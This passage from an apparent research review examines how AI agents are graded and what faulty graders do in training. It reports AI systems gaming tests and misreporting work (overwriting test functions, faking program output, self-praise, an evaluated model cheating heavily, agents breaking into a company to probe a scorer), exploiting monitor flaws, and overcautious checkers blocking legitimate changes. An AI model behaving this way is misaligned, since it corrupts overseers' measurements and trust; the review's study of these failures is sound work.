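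The rule also requires gold information about whether the task expects a change. Im suggests a company could specify this for each type of request. That would work for a question about opening hours. But whether an agent should cancel a booking depends on the ticket, so the company would need a separate answer for each customer.

Eleven cases are also very few. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 6 of them without the policy, and even if the attempts are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its pass rate runs from 23 to 83 per cent. The study covers only two domains, an airline and a shop. Without safeguards, forbidden changes occurred in 19.3 per cent of airline attempts but only 0.8 per cent of shop attempts. All the judges ran on OpenAI models. Calling every attempt compliant would have been right about 69 per cent of the time, and none of the four main graders did better on policy compliance.

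A grader that reads only part of a trace can reject a legitimate change, as happened with one of the safeguards. A model had to approve each change but received only the first 800 characters of each recent message. In one attempt, the order's status began at character 950. The model rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because it couldn't confirm that the order was still pending, and the agent never made the change. Overall, the safeguards didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes.

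### How well model judges read traces

Im cites Mohammadi's *trajectory-judge* (2026) as finding that judges notice only 45 per cent of the defects in a trace when the final answer is correct. But the judge in that test saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, not the trace.

Mohammadi planted single faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk. To measure whether a judge really detects a fault, he compared how often it flags the faulty run with how often it flags the clean run from which that one was made:

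$$D = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{faulty run}) - P(\text{flag} \mid \text{clean original})$$

For faults that didn't affect the outcome, the judge flagged 45 per cent of the faulty runs, but *D* was only 0.048. It must also have flagged about 40 per cent of the clean originals, so it barely distinguished faulty runs from clean ones. *D* was much higher when the judge saw every step. On faults that left the reply unchanged, *D* was 0.69 when the judge was told to assess only the reply and 1.00 when it was told to check each step.

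This is encouraging, but planted faults in a scripted support desk are probably easier to recognise than a cancellation that is wrong only because of a clause in an airline's policy. The web traces in *AgentRewardBench* are messier. Lù and colleagues had six experts review attempts by four models on five benchmarks and record whether each attempt succeeded, whether the agent took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck in a loop. When two experts labelled the same attempt, they agreed about its success 89 per cent of the time.

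| Grader | Share of the attempts it passed that had succeeded (precision) | Share of successful attempts that it passed (recall) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The benchmarks' own programs | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge | 68.8% | 81.6% |

None of the 12 judges had a precision above 70 per cent, so at least three in ten of the attempts they passed had failed. In one such attempt, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. The programs made the opposite mistake more often, failing attempts that had succeeded. One rejected a full sentence that correctly named Acadia National Park because the answer had to be only the park's name.

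Judging how the agent worked was even harder. When a GPT-4o mini judge flagged possible side effects, it was right only about 7 per cent of the time. Its warnings about loops were right at least 78 per cent of the time, perhaps because repetition is visible in the trace, while identifying a side effect requires deciding which actions were unnecessary. Adding the text structure of the final page to the screenshot lowered the judge's precision on success from 64.5 to 62.1 per cent.

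These judges ran on models from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones are much better at some of this work.

### Grading each step

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) divides 305 computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, which the agent has to complete in order. For every step in a trace, people recorded which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step made progress on it or completed it. This took more than 5,000 hours.

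The table compares two people's independent labels with those of the best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. The last two columns give F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, averaged over the possible answers.

| Question about a step | Kappa between two people | Person's F1 score | Judge's F1 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which subgoal is the agent pursuing? | 0.99 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 0.85 | 91.6 | 61.9 |
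| Does the step make progress? | 0.87 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 0.94 | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge is nearly as good as a person at telling whether the agent has completed a subgoal, which amounts to checking a small result. It is much worse at telling whether a step helped. Wang and colleagues point out that if a step adds a function to a program but also introduces a bug, graders could reasonably disagree about whether it was progress. The judge also underestimated how many subgoals were infeasible, putting the figure at 5 per cent in its step-by-step labels, compared with 15 per cent for people.

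Subgoals still help a developer tell an early failure from a late one, as other partial credit does, and they also reveal wasted effort. In one attempt, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions. Grading a trace this way cost about 82 cents with the best judge.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, grade the quality of each turn instead of its progress towards a subgoal. Their benchmark, from the Chinese company Meituan, has 320 tasks in eight fields. A model judge scores each turn *t* on whether it pursues the right goal (*g*), how efficient it is (*e*), how well it uses the available information (*i*) and whether the agent verifies its results (*v*). Each score lies between 0 and 1, and the turn's total is

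$$s_t = g_t\,(0.4\,e_t + 0.4\,i_t + 0.2\,v_t)$$

The process score is the average over all turns. In the following example, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a university paper and work out the volume of a fish bag.

| Turn | Goal | Efficiency | Information | Verification | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searches for the paper | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.860 |
| Opens a relevant page | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.630 |
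| Opens an irrelevant page | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.066 |
| Opens the right source | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.738 |
| Searches for confirmation | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.738 |
| Gives the correct answer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.940 |

The average gives a process score of 0.662. An attempt passes if its process score is at least 0.60 and its result score is at least 0.75, so this attempt passes. But if the agent had opened one more page as irrelevant as the third, the average would have dropped to 0.577 and the attempt would have failed despite its correct answer. Anyone who searches the web opens some useless pages, and opening two doesn't mean the agent found the answer by luck.

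Wu and colleagues say that the process threshold removes 21.2 per cent of passes as lucky. One could confirm that these passes were luck by checking whether the agents fail more often when they repeat the same tasks. The reported correlation of 0.47 between process scores and success shows only that the two tend to go together.

The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed well with the average of three human experts (kappa 0.85), but that figure comes from only 50 turns. It also wrote most of the rubrics, using 40 by human experts as examples, and ranked first among the tested agents at passing all three attempts at a task. Judges from other companies gave fairly similar scores, with an average correlation of 0.81, which makes a large bias in its own favour less likely but doesn't rule out a small one.

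### Good routes that the author didn't foresee

The main objection to scoring the trace is that it can penalize a valid method that the task's author hadn't thought of. One of *ClawTrack*'s tasks asks the agent to delete every to-do item with "Test" in its title. The agent has to list the matching items and get the user's confirmation first. If it deletes the right items without asking, it scores 0. Asking is safer, since an item called "Test results from Dr Rao" could be important, but a user who has just given a clear instruction may find the question annoying.

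Graders can also enforce requirements that aren't in the policy. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a model that checks an agent's changes in τ²-bench before they take effect. It rejected a customer's explicit "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment" because the reply lacked a particular wording that the policy doesn't require. In another task, it required the agent to offer insurance again after the customer had declined. The agent passed two of four attempts at that task with the checker and all four without it. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025) reports a case in which an agent was faulted for calling a nonexistent tool named "think" although it had followed every airline rule.

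A company may still have good reasons to require particular steps. In an example from *AgentTrustCI* (2026), the agent is only allowed to look up a product directly, so it fails if it searches the catalogue first, even if it then gives the right description. The workflow's owner decides whether the extra search is acceptable. The owner may object because searches cost money, but the grader can't infer that from the answer.

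The usual reply to the objection is that a grader can prohibit certain actions without prescribing how the agent does the task. "Never refund an order without the customer's consent" lets the agent find the order in any way and ask in its own words. Code can enforce many such rules. *LEANGUARD* (2026) blocks calls that the policy prohibits outright and calls that don't fit the current state, such as cancelling a flight that has already left. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found that 78 per cent of failures by a cheap agent handling airline tasks left the database in a wrong state without any error message. Their checks compare each proposed change with the database and can reliably block known kinds of forbidden change, but don't ensure that the agent completes the task. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn use a model to extract rules from the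 agent's instructions and then check the whole trace against them.

This reply works less well for skipped checks. "Don't cancel before checking whether the customer has flown" prescribes a step, even though it is worded as a prohibition. *Soteria* requires one particular check, although its agent had already retrieved the booking, which may have contained the answer. The rule could instead prohibit cancelling a trip that the customer has partly flown. That would let the agent choose its own steps, but an agent that never checked would pass whenever the ticket was unused, and scoring the trace would add nothing to scoring the result.

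Scoring the trace also fails when people interpret the rule differently. *Soteria* treats the upgrade before the cancellation as a forbidden workaround, whereas Anthropic called a similar upgrade by Claude Opus 4.5 legitimate. The final database matched the gold state, which suggests that the expected solution included the upgrade and that the benchmark's author may have agreed with Anthropic.

*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows that pass a check at every step but still break the policy as a whole. For example, an agent that needs approval for refunds above $100 could give the same customer $90 three times. A limit on the total would catch this, but only if whoever wrote the rules thought to include one. Rules are also hard to write for tools that can do almost anything. In one of *LEANGUARD*'s tests, 13 per cent of the calls it blocked used tools whose effects it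 couldn't model, such as general shell commands. It blocked these calls whether or not they were harmful.

Finally, an agent that refuses every request breaks no prohibition, so the grading also has to reward doing the work. Prohibitions are therefore most useful as a veto on top of a grade for the result. For a credit memo, the trace can show that the agent opened the bakery's accounts and didn't email them to a stranger, but not that it judged the loan well. A grader that awards points for every file opened would also favour the agent that opens the most files.

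Softer process scores seem better suited to choosing which traces a model should imitate, where wrongly rejecting a good trace does little harm. Wu and colleagues tested this by training three models on 5,000 traces with correct results. Choosing the traces with the highest process scores worked better than choosing at random. For the largest model, the average result score was 0.637, compared with 0.551 for random selection. The average result score is a fairer measure than the pass rate, which also depends on the process judge that selected the traces.

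## What happens when a model is trained on faulty grades?

Many buyers of environments consider an agent just good enough if it completes a hard office task in 3 per cent of its attempts. Suppose a grader accepts 90 per cent of such an agent's correct attempts and 5 per cent of its incorrect ones. Of 1,000 attempts, 30 are correct and 970 are incorrect. The grader accepts 27 of the correct attempts and about 49 of the incorrect ones, so only 36 per cent of the rewarded attempts are correct. If the grader accepted only 1 per cent of the incorrect attempts, 74 per cent of the rewarded attempts would be correct.

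On easier tasks, the same grader does far less harm.

| True pass rate | Correct share of rewarded attempts, 5% false passes | Correct share, 1% false passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 25% | 86% | 97% |
| 3% | 36% | 74% |
| 1% | 15% | 48% |

False passes do the most damage on hard tasks because the grader sees so many bad attempts that it could accept by mistake. False fails have little effect on these tasks. If the grader accepted every good attempt at the 3 per cent task, the share of passed attempts that are correct would rise only from 36 to 38 per cent.

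In GRPO, with eight attempts per group and 5 per cent false passes, 26 per cent of groups contain no good attempt but at least one false pass. In those groups, the model learns only from the grader's mistakes. Just 20 per cent of groups contain a good attempt that the grader accepts.

### Random errors mostly slow learning down

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can still improve when most of its rewards go to bad work, provided the grading errors are random. Errors are random if every bad attempt has the same chance of passing, say 5 per cent, whatever the agent did. If good attempts pass 90 per cent of the time, each one is 18 times as likely to earn a reward as a bad one. Bad attempts earn more rewards in total because there are so many of them, but no particular way of failing gains an advantage over good work.

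Rad and colleagues calculate how far the average advantage of good attempts exceeds that of bad ones:

$$E[A \mid \text{good}] - E[A \mid \text{bad}] = \frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

TPR is the share of good attempts that the grader accepts, FPR is the share of bad attempts it accepts, and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. The model improves if *J* is positive and gets worse if *J* is negative. In the example, *J* is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. When the researchers trained a small model on Python tasks with random errors added, its accuracy rose or fell as the formula predicts.

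The errors still slow learning. At a true pass rate of 3 per cent, σ is 0.171 with a perfect grader and 0.264 with the faulty one. The difference in advantage falls from 1/0.171 = 5.9 to 0.85/0.264 = 3.2, so the model learns about 55 per cent as fast. At a true pass rate of 25 per cent, the figure is 84 per cent. False passes cause nearly all of the slowdown at the 3 per cent pass rate, since a grader that made only the false fails would slow learning by about 5 per cent.

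False fails can be far more common than that, though. In one dataset, more than 38 per cent of the mathematics answers that a rule-based checker had rejected were correct, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). *TinyV* (2025), which also examined rule-based checkers of mathematics answers, found that ordinary words in the answers were the main cause of wrong rejections and that these errors slow training.

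### Errors that a model can learn to produce

Most real graders make systematic errors rather than random ones. A weak software test accepts the same wrong program every time, and a model judge that gives higher scores to confident prose will probably keep doing so.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested how much faulty grades affect training. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where code can always find the right answer, and built faults into the grader. With a perfect grader, the models' success rate rose from about 20 to 90 per cent.

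| Fault in the grader | Effect on true success |
| --- | --- |
| Random errors | Slower improvement, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers written in a common format | Slower improvement, similar final level |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

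The two words had different effects because of what the models wrote around them. With "Certainly", a model put the word at the start and still did most of the arithmetic properly. It stopped improving once nearly every attempt earned a reward, because there were no longer differences in reward to learn from. With "python", a model wrote what looked like a program and made up its output. Training rewarded this habit, and the model unlearned the arithmetic.

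A grader with a lower initial error rate can do more harm in training, so auditing that rate alone can lead to choosing the worse grader. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses only on one side of the right answer, the grader made fewer false passes at the start, but the models ended up worse. The models probably learned from the one-sided fault to aim too high or too low.

Models can also learn to avoid having correct work marked wrong. When a grader rejected every answer in English, one of two models switched to Chinese, and the other padded its answers with repeated English words, which fooled the program that detected the language. Both still got better at arithmetic. But an airline agent that always scores 0 for a permitted cabin upgrade would learn to stop offering it, which would raise its score but make its service worse.

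Reward hacking is learning to produce the grader's errors. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into three parts:

$$\text{score} = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

Here *r* is the true quality of the work, *B* is what the judge's biases add to the grade, and *ε* is random error. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the average *B* while true quality stays the same or falls. In an office task, a rubric might give a point if a report says that the accounts balance, and an agent might learn to write this without opening the accounts. In a coding task whose tests use only three inputs, an agent might learn to write a program that stores those three answers and fails on every other input.

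A model won't necessarily learn to exploit every consistent error. Zhang (2026, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*) trained small models on 250 short programming tasks. Half of the runs used the original tests for the reward, about three per task, and the other half used a newer set of about 105 per task. The original tests inflated the rewards by 8.4 percentage points. Zhang audited all 2,821 of the main model's attempts that were rewarded under the original tests but failed the newer ones, and confirmed that about 48 per cent were wrong programs.

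Yet on new tasks, the models trained with the better tests were only 0.2 points ahead (at most 0.75 points, with 95 per cent confidence). False passes didn't become more common during training, and the untrained models had already been making the same mistakes. A likely reason is that each false pass rewarded one wrong program for one task, so there was no general trick to learn. But the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for just 400 steps, so a larger model might have found one.

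### What happens when a trick works everywhere

In *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B has to solve programming problems, and a function called run_tests() checks its code. On every task, the model can cheat by writing its own run_tests(), which replaces the real one. The prompt includes the function's name but not the fact that the model can replace it.

Before training, the model exploited this loophole, or tried to, in 0.09 per cent of attempts. When trained using GRPO with 16 attempts per problem, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps in every run. After training, it cheated on 79 per cent of the evaluation problems, even though the function now had a different name. In another 14 per cent, it solved the problem correctly but replaced the tests anyway. Some of its fake tests did nothing, and others printed the expected values without comparing them to anything.

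The research group EleutherAI had much more trouble getting models to cheat. For *Investigating reward hacking*, it trained larger Qwen models on about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of loophole. Each problem had an exploitable grader and a secure one, and EleutherAI measured cheating by the difference between their scores. This difference grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and part of it came from honest but faulty programs that passed weak tests. The models learned to hack at a useful rate only when the prompt told them to look for loopholes.

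The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. A single loophole that works everywhere earns a reward whenever the model tries it, while a model facing 26 loopholes has to discover each one or learn a general habit of looking for them. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen models don't easily form this habit. To check, it trained models to imitate 13 of the kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for loopholes, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each exploited about 35 per cent of them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS exploited about 25 per cent and Qwen less than 5 per cent. The same faulty grader could therefore do much more harm to one model than to another.

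### Does cheating spread to other behaviour?

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of whether a model that learns to cheat in training also learns to misbehave elsewhere. Zhang cites it as evidence that reward hacking can lead to broad misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour well beyond the tasks where the model learned to cheat. According to *Steering RL Training*, Anthropic prevented this spread by penalising hacks or by *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable, then removing that instruction when people use the model. This is meant to stop the model from connecting the hack with misbehaviour in general.

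Attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* found no broad misalignment in models based on Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone. It also describes a reproduction by the UK's AI Security Institute that did find some, mostly in tests of whether a model would disable a monitor or frame a colleague. Even where the effect was strongest, the rates were only about 4 to 12 per cent, and they varied widely between runs. Learning to cheat therefore seems able to lead to broader misalignment but doesn't always do so, and the outcome may depend on the model and what it had learned beforehand.

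### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

Programming loopholes are fairly easy to recognise by reading the code. It is harder to tell whether a model trained on rubrics is improving, because longer and more confident answers can look better.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a model at Scale AI to answer medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o mini graded the answers in some training runs, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B graded them in others. A panel of three stronger models from different companies regraded the answers with the same rubrics, but its grades didn't affect training.

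With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Before training, GPT-4o mini had wrongly credited about 10 per cent of all medical criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the criteria for which the model gained credit during training, and measured the share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected.

| Judge in training | Wrong share of new credit, medicine | Wrong share of new credit, science |
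| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

On HealthBench, an outside medical test, the model trained with GPT-4o mini as its judge improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

Both judges made similar mistakes. They gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, treated implied points as stated, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. When grading a credit memo, for example, a judge might accept a general remark about "customer risk" when the rubric requires a mention of the bakery's dependence on one supermarket.

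A better judge can't make up for a poor rubric. The panel of three judges preferred the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B on 85.8 per cent of the medical questions when it compared answers using the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when it compared them without rubrics. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual accuracy by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

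The rubrics largely explain this. About 90 per cent of their weight went to criteria that reward including something, and only about 9 per cent to criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content. A model can therefore meet more criteria by writing more, even if some of the additions are false. Mahmoud and colleagues don't claim to have proved this, since they didn't retrain the model with different weights. The models on their judging panel may also share biases, and they ran each configuration only once. Still, the judges changed their preference when the rubric was removed, which a simple difference in judging ability can't explain.

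Wang and colleagues avoided having to measure true quality by planting a bias in the grades. They trained Qwen3-4B on an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 for a feature with no value of its own, such as self-praise or particular words. In six of eight settings, the model learned to earn the bonus while the ordinary score stalled or fell. The table shows results on outside tests for models trained to follow instructions and models trained on medical questions.

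| Reward in training | Instruction-following test | HealthBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Ordinary judge | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

When the model was trained to follow instructions, hacking began after 116 steps with the bonus for particular words, but after 478 with the bonus for self-praise. Early in training, the words had appeared slightly more often in successful answers than in failed ones, while self-praise had been more common in failed answers. The easiest habit for a model to exaggerate may therefore be a harmless one that is already more common in good answers.

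Self-praise also raises scores from judges without a planted bonus. *OPD Before RL* (2026) regraded responses that claimed to be correct, telling the judge not to give credit for the claims alone and to quote the text that met each criterion. The average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42, though some of this drop may come from the requirement to quote evidence rather than from denying credit for the claims.

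### The same problem in testing

A tester who catches a model cheating has to decide how to count the attempt. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, faced this decision in June 2026 when it was measuring the *50 per cent time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness.

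| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

R&D World reports that the confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that discarding the cheating attempts removed data from several long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may also underestimate the model, because it might have completed the task honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there.

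An agent's interest in how its grader works can have consequences outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR later investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in finding out how the scorer worked.

These findings seem to conflict with the view of Barber and Denain's interviewees that models had become less prone to reward hacking, but both could be true. Labs may have trained away the common tricks and closed many loopholes, while more capable models find tricks that their predecessors couldn't. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* made a similar argument in 2025. In one of its examples, OpenAI's o3 had to write faster code but copied the reference program's output instead, and its notes described this as a "cheating route". The interviewees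 were also describing many models, while METR measured only one.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to keep the grader out of the agent's reach. In *Steering RL Training*, running the tests in a separate program would have closed the loophole. Hidden checks also help when tests are weak. For an expense report, the agent might know that the total has to be right but not that code also compares each line with its receipt. But a check can't stay entirely hidden if it affects the reward, because the model can learn from its scores what the check requires. More checks also create more chances to reject good work.

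A lab can mix a cheap, faulty grader with an expensive, accurate one. Egashira and colleagues used a perfect grader in one training step out of ten, which largely fixed the cases where the model had stopped improving, though "python" required it in every second step. In most cases, the model kept the rewarded habit and combined it with correct work. For office tasks, the accurate grader might be a human expert or a judge that opens every file, but neither is perfect.

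*Rubric Dropout* (2026) varies the rubric instead. At each training step, it drops a random part of the criteria, so the model never trains on exactly the same reward for long. Dropping 30 to 50 per cent worked best. A stronger judge that wasn't used in training scored the resulting models up to 3 per cent higher on a hard version of HealthBench and up to 7 per cent higher on a research test. The method adds almost no overhead, but it can't add a criterion that the rubric's author forgot.

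Developers can also use a monitor to detect cheating. *Steering RL Training* compared subtracting a penalty from a flagged attempt's reward with excluding the attempt from training. With a perfect monitor, the penalty reduced cheating to about zero and exclusion reduced it to 0.9 per cent. Exclusion worked less well because the model still got rewards for correct solutions that also replaced the tests, which reinforced the habit of replacing them. Both methods preserved the model's ability to program.

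Monitors make mistakes, and penalizing honest work by mistake discourages it. With less accurate monitors, penalties prevented more cheating than exclusion did, but they also did more damage to programming ability. Here too, a monitor's average error rate was a poor guide to how well it worked. Penalties from a monitor that read the model's internal activity eliminated cheating, although the monitor was right only 80 per cent of the time. Penalties from another monitor, which was right 90 per cent of the time and made its mistakes at random, left an average cheating rate of 15 per cent. That average comes from three runs, and the model learned to cheat in only one of them, so the comparison is weak. In some runs with other monitors, the model learned to exploit the monitor's flaws.

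People can also review high-scoring traces, since successful hacks end up there. If a hack appears in 2 per cent of them, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has a 13 per cent chance of missing it. If it appears in half, she will almost certainly find it in the first ten, but by the time a hack is that common, the model has already learned it. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads training records and looks for the point at which hacking begins. This saves human time, though the agent may share the judge's biases.

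A second judge kept out of training can show when to stop. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with GPT-4o mini, this judge was a panel of models, and the training score kept rising after the panel's score had peaked. The panel requires three calls to expensive models for every criterion, so the researchers also tried a cheaper signal. They had the model answer with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answer without the rubric. While this likelihood rose, the model was still learning the rubric's requirements. Within each run, the likelihood correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked at about the same time. Neither signal can reveal a bad rubric, because both depend on the rubric. Finding one requires somebody to judge the answers without it. If a lab repeatedly adjusts its training to raise the second judge's score, that judge also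 becomes part of the training.

False fails need a different remedy. Cai and colleagues send a random sample of rejected answers to a small model for a second opinion, estimate how often the grader is wrong, and adjust the training signal to compensate. With the error rates from the opening example, one of their corrections would count an accepted attempt as 1.12 and a rejected one as −0.06, so that good work earns 1 on average and bad work earns 0. GRPO's usual normalisation would cancel this adjustment, so they put the corrected values directly into the update. The correction relies on roughly stable error rates, but these change once a model learns to exploit the grader.

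The most direct remedy is to repair the task, preferably before training. *RubricArmor* (2026) does this for rubrics, since the defects that make hacking possible remain if a lab changes only the training procedure. Zhang's method for finding weak tests takes little compute. It samples 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counts how many pass the original tests but fail stricter ones. These counts correlated at 0.80 with the false passes that later earned rewards, so a builder could use them to repair the worst tasks first. But someone has to write the stricter tests, and for a credit memo the strictest check available may be another expert's opinion.

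## Do skills and scores carry over to other work?

A model trained in a simulated shop may become better at customer service in general, or it may only learn that shop's tools and what its grader accepts. Researchers can find out by testing the model on other work before and after training. Anyone who wants to use an agent will also worry about whether a high score in a simulated office means it will be useful in a real one.

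### From one simulated shop to other software

Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI ran this experiment with CoreCraft, the company's simulated computer-parts shop. They used GRPO to train GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, for one pass through 1,000 tasks. A model judge compared each final response with the task's rubric, and the reward was the share of criteria the response met.

After training, the model met every criterion on 36.8 per cent of 150 CoreCraft tasks it hadn't trained on, up from 25.4 per cent. Its new score was level with GPT-5.1's and slightly above Claude Opus 4.5's. But these tasks used the same shop, tools and style of rubric as the training tasks, so the model may have improved partly by learning what the judge accepts.

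The outside tests are better evidence.

| Test | What the agent does | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, parallel calls | Calls several functions at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-bench, shop tasks | Serves customers of another simulated shop | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon | Completes long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

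τ²-bench grades its shop tasks with code, and Toolathlon grades the results of the agent's actions. Neither grades in CoreCraft's style, so a model that had only learned to get high scores from CoreCraft's judge wouldn't have improved on either benchmark.

The τ²-bench result is less surprising, since the benchmark and the training environment both simulate customer service at an online shop. The gain of 7.4 points amounts to only eight or nine of the 115 tasks, and Mehta and colleagues give no margin of error for it. Toolathlon differs more from the training environment. Its 108 tasks include managing computing jobs and grading students' assignments, and the researchers ran them all three times. The trained model solved 19 tasks in all three runs, compared with 10 before training, so it had become more reliable as well as more capable.

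Mehta and colleagues argue that the model improved most on Toolathlon tasks with a structure like CoreCraft's, such as looking up data in several steps and applying conditions to it. The published category scores cover only the trained model, so readers can't check where the model improved most. In all three outside tests, the agent calls named tools, as it does in CoreCraft, so the results don't show whether the model would get better at clicking through screens.

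### Learning from a stronger model's attempts

WorkForge, which builds workplaces from real files, trains models by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. Researchers at Tencent and Fudan University had a stronger model, GLM 5.3, attempt the tasks, then trained two smaller models to reproduce its 16,665 traces. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* reports very different gains for the two smaller models. The scores below include partial credit.

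| Test | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base | Qwen3.5-27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPval | 45.5 → 73.6 | 79.4 → 82.4 |
| APEX-Agents | 5.0 → 21.3 | 25.7 → 29.9 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 11.4 → 28.7 | 32.7 → 33.9 |

The larger gains were for a *base model*, which has learned to predict text but hasn't yet been trained to act as an assistant. Almost any good set of traces would teach such a model a lot about following instructions and using tools. Qwen3.5-27B had already been trained as an assistant, and WorkForge added only 1 to 4 points to its scores on these tests. The smaller gains are a more realistic guide for a company that wants to improve a finished model.

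A second imitation study got better results with a finished model. *WorkGenesis* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Beihang University and Endless Frontier. The system finds a real file on the web, and a language model writes the rest of the material, the request and the rubric around it. An agent then attempts the task. For each criterion the agent misses, the system determines whether the agent, the task or the rubric caused the failure, and it repairs faulty tasks and rubrics before using them.

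The researchers built 20,000 tasks for 65 occupations this way, had GLM-5.2 attempt them, and trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the traces of those attempts. JobBench, one of their outside tests, consists of work that professionals most want to delegate.

| Test | Before training | After training | GLM-5.2, the model it imitated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPval, rubric score | 82.6 | 86.7 | 90.3 |
| GDPval, Elo rating | 1053 | 1352 | 1510 |
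| APEX-Agents, pass rate | 13.4% | 25.2% | 29.7% |
| JobBench, main set | 15.0 | 25.2 | 33.8 |

The trained model closed half to three-quarters of the gap with GLM-5.2 but didn't overtake it on any test. This kind of training is useful for making a small, cheap model better at office work. The result doesn't show that simulated workplaces can improve the strongest models, because a frontier lab has no better model to imitate.

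These outside tests also resemble the training more closely than CoreCraft's did. A WorkGenesis task has a request, a folder of reference files and a rubric with dozens of criteria, much like a GDPval task. The researchers used the same harness, Stirrup, for the training traces and the tests. But models from OpenAI and Google graded the tests, while GLM-5.2 graded the training tasks, so the gains are unlikely to come from learning to satisfy one particular grader.

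### Does it matter which traces a model imitates?

The WorkForge team tested this with sets of 1,000 traces. Traces chosen by the average of a programmatic score and a judge's score gave better results on both Agents' Last Exam and APEX-Agents than traces chosen by either score alone.

| How the traces were chosen | Agents' Last Exam | APEX-Agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programmatic score of at least 0.7 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
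| Judge's score of at least 0.7 | 15.6 | 11.2 |
| Average of the two of at least 0.7 | 22.1 | 15.4 |

In another experiment, a model trained on 1,000 traces picked at random scored 15.7 on Agents' Last Exam. Selecting traces with a single grader therefore seems to have been no better than picking them at random, possibly because each grader misses what the other detects.

The paper reports no results from repeated training runs, so a lab shouldn't count on a gain of six or seven points. Combining the two graders is still reasonable, because it takes little extra work once the lab has them.

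### Do trained agents just work longer?

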